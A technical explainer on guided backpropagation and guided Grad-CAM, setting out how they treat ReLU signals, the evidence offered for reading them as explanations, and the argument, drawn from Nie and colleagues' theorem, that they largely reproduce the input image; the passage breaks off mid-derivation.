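# Why guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM give unreliable explanations of ReLU and residual networks

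## What guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM compute

Guided backpropagation shows which parts of an image a neural network responds to when it assigns the image to a class. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* to get sharper pictures of what the higher layers of a network had learned. It produces a map the size of the image, usually crisp, in which the outlines and textures of objects stand out. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) multiplied this map by a much coarser one that locates the evidence for a chosen class, and called the product guided Grad-CAM. Researchers and engineers read both maps as explanations of a network's decisions. Much of the dispute over that reading concerns a single step in the calculation, the treatment of negative signals at a common component called the ReLU.

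### The network and its gradient

A convolutional network turns a grid of pixel values into one score per class. Its convolutional layers slide small filters over their input. A filter is a little grid of weights, and at each position the layer multiplies those weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The grid of sums that one filter produces is a feature map. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value by zero and leaves positive values alone:

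$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$$

A unit is active on this image if its input is positive, and off otherwise. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the standard design as a series of such stages, with pooling layers that shrink the feature maps along the way and fully connected layers at the end. The last layer has one raw output for each class, called the logit and written $S_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

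How much would the logit for "cat" change if one pixel became slightly brighter? The answer is the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel, and the derivatives for all pixels together make up the gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the map with a linear classifier, whose score is $S_c(I)=w_c^{T}I+b_c$ for an image $I$. There the size of each weight in $w_c$ directly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

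$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Large entries of $w$ mark the pixels where a small change moves the score most. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit instead of the probability because, as they explained for a related technique in the same paper, the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

One backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives. It starts at the logit with the value 1 and applies the chain rule layer by layer. Each layer receives a signal, the derivative of the logit with respect to the layer's output, and converts it into the derivative with respect to the layer's input. A convolution convolves the signal with the flipped filter. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, sends the signal back to the position that held the maximum.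 A ReLU passes the signal unchanged where the unit was active and sets it to zero where the unit was off, because a tiny change to a negative input leaves the output at zero.

### Three rules at a ReLU

A ReLU receives an input $y$ in the forward pass and a signal $R$ from the layers above in the backward pass. The forward mask records which ReLUs had $y>0$ on a given image. In the true gradient, this mask alone determines whether a ReLU passes $R$ back or replaces it with zero.

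DeconvNet, an earlier method that Zeiler and Fergus presented in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to reveal the inputs that excite individual feature maps, has a different rule. It discards the forward mask and looks only at the sign of the incoming signal, keeping $R$ where it is positive. This added step is the backward ReLU. Guided backpropagation applies the forward mask and the backward ReLU together. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, wrote the rules in a common notation, which comes to this, with $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

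$$
\begin{aligned}
T_{\text{gradient}} &= \mathbb{1}[y>0]\;R\\
T_{\text{DeconvNet}} &= \mathbb{1}[R>0]\;R\\
T_{\text{guided}} &= \mathbb{1}[y>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R>0]\;R
\end{aligned}
$$

$T$ is the signal that continues down towards the pixels. The three methods are identical everywhere else in the network, so Nie and colleagues observe that they would all give the same map in a purely linear model.

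Four units are enough to show the differences.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $y$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Incoming signal $R$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 is active and raises the logit, so all three rules pass its signal. Unit 2 is off, so its gradient is zero, but DeconvNet still passes the signal. Unit 3 is active and lowers the logit, so its gradient is −1, but DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set the signal to zero. Unit 4 is off and its signal is negative, so all three rules block it.

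Guided backpropagation keeps the ReLU's ordinary backward rule and also removes negative signals. If it ignored the ReLU, as is often stated, unit 2 would come out as 1 in the last row. DeconvNet is the method that ignores the ReLU's input, as Springenberg and colleagues point out when they introduce their modification of it. According to Captum's documentation page *attribution algorithms*, both methods "override" the backpropagation of ReLU functions so that only non-negative gradients pass, and a reader could take this to mean that the original rule no longer applies. In Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop*, however, the backward step first sets the signal to zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative, then removes the negative signals that remain. Captum gets the same result by rectifying the signal after the ordinary backward step through the ReLU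 has applied the forward mask. For DeconvNet, it rectifies the signal that came in from above.

Guided backpropagation keeps the network's own ReLU and also rectifies derivatives during the backward pass. The function the network computes does not include this second rectification, so the guided map is not the derivative of the logit or of any other network output. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this in a figure caption, where they call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

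Guided backpropagation repeats the added step at every ReLU, so the signal that reaches a lower layer has already been altered by the layers above. Suppose an active unit one layer down feeds unit 1 with weight 1 and unit 3 with weight 2. The true signal at that lower unit is $1\cdot 1+2\cdot(-1)=-1$, so raising its activity lowers the logit. Guided backpropagation drops unit 3's negative contribution, which makes the signal $+1$. A unit that counts against the class therefore appears to support it, so the guided map is not just the positive half of the gradient map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists the inability to identify negative influence as a clear drawback of both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation.

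The finished map can still contain negative numbers. After the lowest ReLU, the backward pass goes through one more convolution, whose filters have negative weights, and the result is not rectified. The displayed image then depends on how the software converts each pixel's three signed colour values into one brightness. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on this conversion and tried ten versions of it. They also tried applying the modified rule at every ReLU and only at those in convolutional layers, so two maps labelled "guided backpropagation" may come from slightly different calculations.

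### Grad-CAM and the product

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. It goes from the logit down to a late convolutional layer, normally the last, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout and respond to fairly abstract things such as object parts. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, $A^k_{ij}$ its value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight for class $c$, the average of the true gradient over all positions:

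$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative totals:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If two feature maps are $A^1=(4,0,0,2)$ and $A^2=(0,0,3,1)$, with weights of 0.5 and −1, their weighted sum is $(2,0,-3,0)$ and the Grad-CAM map is $(2,0,0,0)$. At the fourth position, the evidence for the class and the evidence against it cancel. Grad-CAM rectifies once, after this cancellation, whereas guided backpropagation rectifies at each ReLU and removes negative terms before they can offset positive ones. Selvaraju and colleagues included the final ReLU because they wanted only features with a positive influence on the class, and they reasoned that negative positions probably belong to other categories in the image. If the weighted sum is negative everywhere, the map is blank, which Arras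 and colleagues observed for some of their inputs.

In a network that averages each final feature map and passes the averages through one linear layer, the weights $\alpha_k^c$ equal the linear layer's weights for class $c$, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM is then equivalent to the older method it is named after, class activation mapping (CAM).

The map is coarse. For the VGG networks, a family of plain convolutional networks common in this literature, it has 14 by 14 values, so on the usual image of 224 by 224 pixels each value stands for a block 16 pixels wide. A cat's head shows up as a warm blob, and the stripes that make it a tiger cat do not show up at all. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted that detail, and took it from guided backpropagation. They enlarge $L^c$ to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values, and multiply it pixel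 by pixel with the guided map $B^c$:

$$G^c=\mathrm{enlarge}(L^c)\odot B^c$$

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map $L^c$ by the guided backpropagation map $B^c$, so a pixel keeps a value only where both are non-zero. The two maps come from separate backward passes. The pass for $L^c$ uses true gradients through the top of the network, while the pass for $B^c$ uses the guided rule through the whole network. Captum's documentation for *Guided GradCAM* includes a warning that every ReLU must be a separate module of the model, because the library cannot properly replace the backward rule of a ReLU called as a plain function. If a model doesn't meet this requirement, the resulting map may be partly an ordinary gradient.

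### Residual blocks

Many image classifiers since 2015 are residual networks, or ResNets. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed them because plain networks became harder to train as they grew deeper, and with the new design they trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A residual block adds its own input to the output of its layers. With input $a$ and layers $F$, the block computes

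$$b=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a+F(a)\big)$$

where in the simplest case $F(a)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1a)$, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ the weights of two layers. The path that carries $a$ around the layers to the addition is the skip connection. It normally changes nothing; where the input and output differ in size, a linear projection can match them.

In the backward pass, a signal that arrives at $b$ goes through the outer ReLU and then along both paths, and the two results are added at $a$. A block of this kind has a ReLU inside $F$ and another after the addition, and guided backpropagation modifies both. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) proposed a variant without the ReLU after the addition, so that signals can travel directly from one block to any other. In that variant, the guided rule does not affect signals that travel along the skip connection.

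ResNets end in global average pooling and a single linear layer, and for this architecture Grad-CAM reduces to CAM. Their last feature maps are 7 by 7, smaller than VGG's for the same image size, so each Grad-CAM value covers a block of the image 32 pixels wide.

### What a reader may ask of an explanation

A map can look good without explaining a network's decision. Someone who wants to know why a network chose "cat" over "dog" can reasonably expect the map to change when they ask about "dog" instead. Selvaraju and colleagues put this class sensitivity first among the properties of a good visual explanation, ahead of fine detail. Arras and colleagues think the demand may be slightly overstated for ordinary classifiers. A network with one label per image detects all the important features whichever class it chooses, and only its final linear layer weights them separately for each class, so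 the maps for two classes should look somewhat alike. This is a fair reason to expect a smaller change, but the map should still change when the true gradients of the two logits differ.

The map should also depend on the weights that produce the decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The explanation is the gradient, $(w_1,w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do. A method whose output did not change with the weights could not help anyone find a fault in them.

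The third requirement, from which Simonyan and colleagues began, is that the map should rank pixels by their influence on the score. A map's faithfulness is how well it does this. A map can meet the other two requirements without being faithful. If the values of a gradient map are shuffled randomly across the image, the result still varies with the class and the weights, but it ranks pixels no better than chance. The usual test of faithfulness alters pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how far the prediction falls, with a random order as the baseline. Even the true gradient may do poorly on this test, because it measures the effect of a very small change to each pixel, while the test usually replaces pixels outright. In a network with many ReLUs, a large change can switch units on or off that a small change would not.

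## The case for reading the maps as explanations

Springenberg and colleagues modified DeconvNet to create guided backpropagation because DeconvNet produced poor pictures of the higher layers in their new image classifier. Instead of max-pooling, the classifier used convolutions that skip positions to shrink its feature maps. On ImageNet, its first guess was wrong for 41.2% of images, compared with 40.7% for a well-known earlier network with about six times as many parameters.

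### Why DeconvNet needed switches

DeconvNet starts from one unit in a high layer, sets the rest of that layer to zero, and runs the network in reverse until it reaches the pixels. Max-pooling complicates this because it has no inverse. If a window holds 1, 7, 2 and 3, the layer passes on the 7 but not its position. Zeiler and Fergus therefore ran the image forward first and recorded the position of each maximum in what they called switches. On the way back, they sent each signal to its recorded position. The resulting picture reflected the layout of the particular image as well as the patterns that activate the unit.

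A network without pooling has no switches, and DeconvNet ignores the forward mask, so the picture it produces for such a network depends only on the unit and the weights, not on the image. Springenberg and colleagues thought such a picture might show what a unit responds to in general. They got clear small patterns for the first three layers, but the pictures for higher layers had no sharp, recognisable structure. Their explanation was that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a single picture can show, while a unit in a high layer responds to many variations of a pattern. For example, a unit that detects dogs' faces reacts to them in many poses and colours, and no single picture covers them all. A sharp picture of such a unit has to show what excites it in a particular image.

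The forward mask makes the map depend on the image by confining the backward signal to units that the image activated. "Striving for Simplicity" treats the pattern of active ReLUs as a substitute for the missing pooling switches. The ordinary gradient uses the same mask, but its maps were less clear. Combining the mask with the backward ReLU produced the sharpest maps.

To compare the methods on equal terms, *Striving for Simplicity* replaced the trained network's strided convolutions with 2 by 2 max-pooling, which gave DeconvNet the switches it needs. DeconvNet failed completely without switches, while guided backpropagation did equally well with and without them. Because adding pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, the paper also compared the methods on CaffeNet, which was trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. Both comparisons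 relied on visual inspection of reconstructions from four images for each layer. The paper concludes that guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures of the image regions that excite a unit. It does not claim that these regions determine how the network classifies the image.

### Why delete the negative signals

The original reason for the backward ReLU was that a negative signal belongs to a unit that lowers the activation under study, so removing negative signals should leave the evidence in favour of that activation.

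In *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) trained a version of VGG-16 to tell which way up a photograph is, and used guided backpropagation to explain its answers. They point out that a pixel can have a large gradient for two reasons: it may activate a feature that supports the answer, or it may suppress a feature that counts against it. In the second case the pixel is evidence that something is absent. An image lacks far more features than it contains, so a map that included all the evidence of absence would be hard to read. Guided backpropagation leaves this evidence out. It highlights a pixel only if, on at least one path from the pixel to the output, every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive.

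Two pixels and two ReLUs show the effect. Let the score be

$$S=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x_2)$$

with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, so that both units are active. Brightening either pixel raises the score at the same rate, and the true gradient is 1 for both. Guided backpropagation gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, because the signal at the second unit is negative. For Joshi and Guerzhoy's purpose this is the desired result. But a network might well judge a photo upright partly because there is no sky along its bottom edge, and a reader who takes black pixels to be unimportant would miss that.

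Joshi and Guerzhoy also go too far when they write that the highlighted pixels never work by depressing features. One positive path is enough for a pixel to appear, even if the pixel also lies on negative paths that outweigh the positive one.

Their examples show why people find the maps persuasive. In a correctly oriented indoor photo, the map highlighted the outline of a light fixture. In an upside-down photo that the network took to be upright, the map highlighted a wine glass, which looks rather like a hanging lamp when upturned. They concluded that the network recognises objects and uses them as cues to orientation. They also had evidence for this that did not depend on the maps, since training went best when they started from the weights of a network that already recognised objects. They call their readings of the individual maps "necessarily speculative", though suggestive.

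### Detail from one map, the class from the other

Selvaraju and colleagues agreed that guided backpropagation has a serious weakness when used to explain a class. For a photo of a cat and a dog, its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical. Grad-CAM separated the two animals but lacked detail. Multiplying the two methods' maps for "tiger cat" gives a guided Grad-CAM map that keeps the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes and removes the dog.

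The Grad-CAM paper got similar results when it took the detail from DeconvNet instead, but DeconvNet's maps had artefacts and were generally noisier. The paper also tested the guided rule inside Grad-CAM's own backward pass. This reduced the error in locating objects slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but made the maps less specific to the class, so the paper kept the true gradient there. Guided backpropagation therefore has to pick out the details that mattered for the class within the region that Grad-CAM highlights.

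Guided Grad-CAM also gave plausible explanations of mistakes, and its maps were class-sensitive, unlike those of guided backpropagation. When VGG-16 labelled a picture of a volcano "sandbar", the guided Grad-CAM map for "sandbar" highlighted the foreground, while the map for "volcano" highlighted the volcano. The maps also changed with the answer in a visual question answering system. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

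### What people could tell from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues then tested the maps on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first study tested whether viewers could tell which class a map was for. The researchers took photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, and made maps for VGG-16 and for AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. They made four maps, one per method, for each of 90 image-class pairs. Forty-three workers chose which of the two objects each map depicted, and each map received nine ratings.

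The second study measured trust in the two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 is more accurate on this collection, with a mean average precision (a common accuracy score for images that may contain several classes) of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. The 54 workers saw one map from each network, always for a case where both had given the same correct answer, and said which network seemed more reliable. A score of +2 meant that VGG-16 seemed clearly more reliable, +1 slightly more reliable, and 0 equally reliable. Negative scores favoured AlexNet.

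| Method | Viewers who named the right class | Average preference for VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 53.33% | not reported |
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | +1.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% | +1.27 |

The fourth method, DeconvNet multiplied by Grad-CAM, also scores 61.23% in the 2017 text of the paper, although the same passage ranks guided Grad-CAM first.

With two options, guessing would be right half the time. Viewers of guided backpropagation maps did no better than that, and viewers of guided Grad-CAM maps did somewhat better. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but they can be roughly estimated from the design. Each method received 810 answers. If all of them were independent, the standard error near 50% would be about 1.8 percentage points. If the nine people who rated each map always agreed, the answers would be equivalent to 90 independent ones, and the standard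 error would be about 5.3 points. Even then, guided Grad-CAM would be about two standard errors above chance, while guided backpropagation's shortfall below 50% could be noise.

So people do learn something about the class from the product, though they still chose the wrong object in nearly four out of ten cases. The first study couldn't have shown whether the highlighted pixels led the network to its answer, because a hand-traced outline of the right object, made without running a network, would have scored close to 100%.

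The trust study is harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation scored +1.00, even though viewers in the first study could not tell which class its maps were for. Apparently people can pick the better network from maps that carry little information about the class. They may have preferred whichever map looked cleaner, and how clean a map looks could depend on the network's architecture as much as on how well it makes decisions. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it cannot separate these possibilities. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from both studies, by covering patches of the image, and guided Grad-CAM did better than guided backpropagation.

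The most convincing practical example in the Grad-CAM paper uses Grad-CAM alone, without guided backpropagation. The researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They balanced the training images by gender and retrained the network, which then did better on a balanced test set. The maps had suggested a fault that the researchers could check by other means.

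### How researchers use the maps now

Both methods remain in use in medicine and engineering. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, applied them to a network for Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a heart-rhythm disorder in which an extra electrical pathway connects the upper and lower chambers of the heart. Doctors treat it by destroying the pathway, so they need to know where it is. The network assigned the pathway to one of 24 regions of the heart and was right for 95.03% of the test recordings. It had three convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU, and no skip connections. The data were 8,842 synthetic electrocardiograms from a computer model of one healthy person's heart.

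The network received each recording as a small image of 200 time steps by 12 leads, the standard views of the heart's electrical activity. Grad-CAM is usually multiplied by guided backpropagation because its map has too few values. That reason did not apply here, because the network's layers never shrink the image and the Grad-CAM map had as many values as the input. Grad-CAM still highlighted broad stretches across several leads, and Ragonesi and colleagues found the product, guided Grad-CAM, more precise than either map alone. To rank the leads, they took the recordings that the network had classified correctly, added up the absolute values of the guided Grad-CAM map in each lead, and divided by the total for all leads. Lead V2, a chest lead, ranked first for pathways on either side of the heart.

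Ragonesi and colleagues concluded from the maps that the network relies on physiologically meaningful patterns rather than spurious correlations. The expert who had generated the data checked the maps and found that they matched the known electrical behaviour of the heart. An earlier study of the same synthetic recordings had also found V2 to be the most sensitive to the position of the pathway. Ragonesi and colleagues treat this agreement cautiously because V2's importance may partly reflect the position of this one person's heart and of the electrodes. They add that no formal method exists for validating such maps on electrocardiograms, so clinical experts have to evaluate them.

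The agreement on V2 is good evidence that V2 carries information about the pathway. It is weaker evidence that the map shows what the network used, because a map that only followed the most distinctive parts of the signal might also rank V2 first. The main text reports no randomization test and no test of how altering V2 affects the prediction. The paper does suggest training smaller networks on the highest-ranked leads. If that worked, it would show that those leads are sufficient for the task, but the original network might still have relied on others.

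Studies of brain scans often pool the maps of many patients. In *Deep Learning for Classifying and Cognitive Profiling of Subcortical Vascular Cognitive Impairment*, the researchers computed a guided backpropagation map for each patient in the test set, ran a statistical test across patients at every point of the brain, and matched the significant points to an atlas of white matter. Pooling removes noise specific to one patient. But the test measures only whether the maps agree with each other, and maps that merely traced the anatomy would also agree, because brains have much the same layout.

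Some users accept the theoretical objection but use the maps anyway. *Explainable Machine Learning for Tower-Radar Monitoring of Wind Turbine Blades* concedes that guided backpropagation is not a true attribution method, because it does not satisfy a set of formal axioms for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The paper still uses guided Grad-CAM, arguing that Grad-CAM does satisfy the axioms and that multiplying the two maps reduces the problem.

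## The case that the maps mostly reproduce the input image

Guided backpropagation drops negative signals before they can offset positive ones, so a pixel can look important even if changing it would not change the score. The formal case against the method starts from this lost cancellation and leads to the stronger claim that the remaining positive signals add up to something close to the input image.

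### Contributions that no longer cancel

Two ReLUs are enough to produce the error. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$$

with $x_1=x_2=1$. Both units are active and the score is $2-1=1$. As long as both inputs are positive, $f$ equals $x_2$, so the gradient is $(0,1)$. In the backward pass, the signal is $+1$ at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $-1$ at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. The $+1$ goes on to both inputs. The $-1$ would cancel it at $x_1$, but guided backpropagation has already replaced the $-1$ with zero. The guided map is $(1,1)$.

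A network that simply computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has the same output for positive inputs, and its guided map is $(0,1)$. The map therefore depends on how a function is wired as well as on what it computes. The discrepancy can be as large as one likes. Take the two networks

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, positive or negative, and that output never depends on $x_1$. At the input $(1,1)$, the shorter network's guided map is $(0,1)$ and the longer network's is $(10,1)$. In the longer network's map, $x_1$ is therefore ten times as bright as $x_2$, the only pixel that affects the output.

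Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed axioms that forbid such results. An attribution is the part of a prediction that a method credits to one input. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They argue that credit for an output should not depend on details that leave the output unchanged, especially since training may settle on either set of weights depending on its starting point. Another axiom requires a zero attribution for any input that does not affect the output. Guided backpropagation breaks both axioms on the longer network above, while the true gradient satisfies them.

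The longer network does process $x_1$, so a defender of the method could argue that a picture of its inner workings should include $x_1$. This is reasonable for someone studying individual units, but it does not help someone who wants to know which pixels the score depends on.

Guided backpropagation can also miss a pixel that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues have an example of this in their appendix, which for positive $x_1$ amounts to

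$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $(3,1)$ both ReLUs are active, the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1,-1)$. Guided backpropagation zeroes the signal of $-1$ that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, so the guided map is $(1,0)$. For any fixed $x_1$ above 1, the output falls steadily as $x_2$ rises from 0 to $x_1-1$, but the map gives $x_2$ zero throughout. The map also depends on how the network is wired. A network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1-x_2)$ has the same output for positive inputs, but its guided map is $(1,-1)$ because the $-1$ comes from a weight applied after the last backward ReLU.

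Sundararajan and colleagues use the example to show that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also break the sensitivity axiom, which requires a non-zero attribution for any input that changes the prediction when it alone is changed. Their main text explains the failure by the forward mask, which DeconvNet does not use, but their appendix correctly explains it by the negative signal. The true gradient also breaks this axiom in some cases. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=2$, but its gradient at $x=2$ is zero. Failing the axiom is therefore not enough to make guided backpropagation worse than the gradient. In the example with $x_2$, though, the gradient is correct and the backward ReLU deletes it.

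Hand-built networks can only show that such errors are possible. In a real network, many filters contribute to each pixel, so the errors might average out. Nie and colleagues calculated the average of these errors.

### Random weights give back the image

Their network has an input layer, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing. Each of its $N$ filters $w_i$ has $p$ weights and slides over $J$ overlapping patches of the image $x$, written $y_1,\dots,y_J$. The logit for class $c$ is

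$$S_c=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}V^c_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y_j)$$

where $V^c_{ij}$ is the output weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the class. In the backward pass, $V^c_{ij}$ is also the signal that arrives at that ReLU. The backward ReLU turns it into $\mathrm{ReLU}(V^c_{ij})$, the forward mask keeps it only if the filter was active on the patch, and the convolution multiplies it by the filter. The guided map, up to a scale factor, is

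$$B^c=\sum_{j}P_j\sum_{i}\mathrm{ReLU}(V^c_{ij})\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\;w_i$$

where $P_j$ puts a patch-sized piece back in the position of patch $j$. Nie and colleagues assume that every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Half of the output weights are negative, and the backward ReLU sets those to zero. The rectified weights have a positive mean of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, which is the same for every class.

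Now take the filters that were active on a patch $y$. Each filter splits into a part that points along $y$ and a part at right angles to it. Whether the filter is active depends only on the part along $y$, which must be positive. The parts at right angles are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so over many filters they cancel. The parts along $y$ all point the same way and cannot cancel:

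$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w\cdot y>0]\;w\big]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The average active filter is therefore a faint copy of the patch that activated it. Because output weights and filters are independent, their means multiply, and with many filters the inner sum for patch $j$ comes close to

$$\frac{N\sigma^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

It remains to put the patches back and add them up. Suppose that all patches have about the same length $L$, and that every pixel lies in the same number $m$ of patches, which is roughly true away from the edges. The overlapping copies then add up to $m$ copies of the image:

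$$B^c\approx\frac{N\sigma^2 m}{2\pi L}\,x$$

Scaling the map for display removes the factor in front, leaving $x$, which does not depend on the class $c$. This is Theorem 1 of Nie and colleagues.

The true gradient differs only in that it keeps the negative output weights as well as the positive ones. Their mean is zero, so the product of the means is zero and the copies of the patch cancel. Nie and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that the gradient map of this network is approximately Gaussian noise. In a small example, the patch is $y=(2,0)$ and the four filters are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Only $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are active on this patch. Each has an output weight of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

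| Weights of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| +1, −1 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| −1, +1 | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |
| −1, −1 | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The guided results average to a vector in the direction of the patch, and the gradients average to nothing.

The assumption about patch lengths is the least realistic, because photographs have bright and dark regions. The formula divides each patch by its own length, so when lengths differ, the map evens out the contrast between regions and is no longer an exact copy. The Gaussian distribution matters less, because the argument requires only that the rectified output weights have a positive mean and that the filters are spread evenly around the direction of the patch.

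Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, accept the result for guided backpropagation and propose a related rule, Rectified Gradient, that passes a signal only where its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. They argue that the theorem does not cover their rule, partly because this product is not Gaussian. In a random network, the non-Gaussian product makes little difference, because the filters that pass the threshold still lean towards the patch and their components perpendicular to it still cancel. These filters therefore also average to the patch's direction.

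Nie and colleagues acknowledge that Leon Sixt found an error in their proof of Theorem 1. The text still contains a mismatch, because the proof projects inactive filters onto the plane perpendicular to the patch, while the formula sets them to zero. The theorem holds because their average is zero either way.

### How many filters it takes

The averages above are exact only for infinitely many filters. For an error of at most $\epsilon$ in the average filter, Nie and colleagues give a sufficient number of the order of

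$$N\sim\frac{p}{\epsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has $p=27$, and they conclude that at most something on the order of a thousand filters keeps the error below 0.1. A unit in a fully connected layer sees the whole image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that means $p=150{,}528$, and the same formula gives about 15 million units. Small filters are therefore the other half of the explanation, alongside the backward ReLU. Without them, no realistic network would have enough units to average out the noise.

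Experiments by Nie and colleagues support this. They gave a photograph of a tabby cat to two random networks, a convolutional one with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units. In the convolutional network, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while DeconvNet and the gradient gave noise. All three methods gave noise in the fully connected network. They then tried fully connected networks with up to 70,000 hidden units, shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels because their computing power was limited. Even the largest gave a worse guided backpropagation map than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The convolutional network had far fewer filters than the bound requires, so the image evidently remains recognisable even with a good deal of error.

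The same reasoning explains why DeconvNet depends on pooling. Without a forward mask, it averages over all filters, active or not, and that average is zero. With max-pooling, it sends signals only to the positions of the maxima, which are usually active units, so the pooling switches largely substitute for the mask. The substitution is imperfect because a window may hold several active units or none, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps. When they added a pooling layer to the random convolutional network, DeconvNet's map became recognisable and the other two maps hardly changed.

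The result is much the same in a deeper random network. The backward signal that reaches the lowest ReLUs is a sum over many random weights, so it is again roughly Gaussian with mean zero. The backward ReLU gives it a positive mean, and the rest of the derivation still applies. This step is approximate because it ignores how each weight affects whether its unit is active. A sharp guided map is not evidence that the network has learned anything about cats, since guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the cat even in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the gradient map was noise.

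### From random to trained weights

Training destroys the independence of the weights, so the theorem no longer applies directly. The filters of a trained first layer mostly respond to edges. If a patch of plain wall activates none of them, the forward mask blocks every signal on its way to that patch, which then appears dark in the map. Higher layers remove more patches, those that lack the patterns their own filters respond to. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery.

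Why should the surviving patches be the same for every class? VGG-16 has fully connected layers on top of its convolutional layers. Let $M_m(x)$ be the guided map of unit $m$ in the lowest fully connected layer, and let $a^c_m$ be the signal that reaches this unit for class $c$ after the backward ReLU. Then

$$B^c=\sum_m a^c_m\,M_m(x),\qquad a^c_m\ge 0$$

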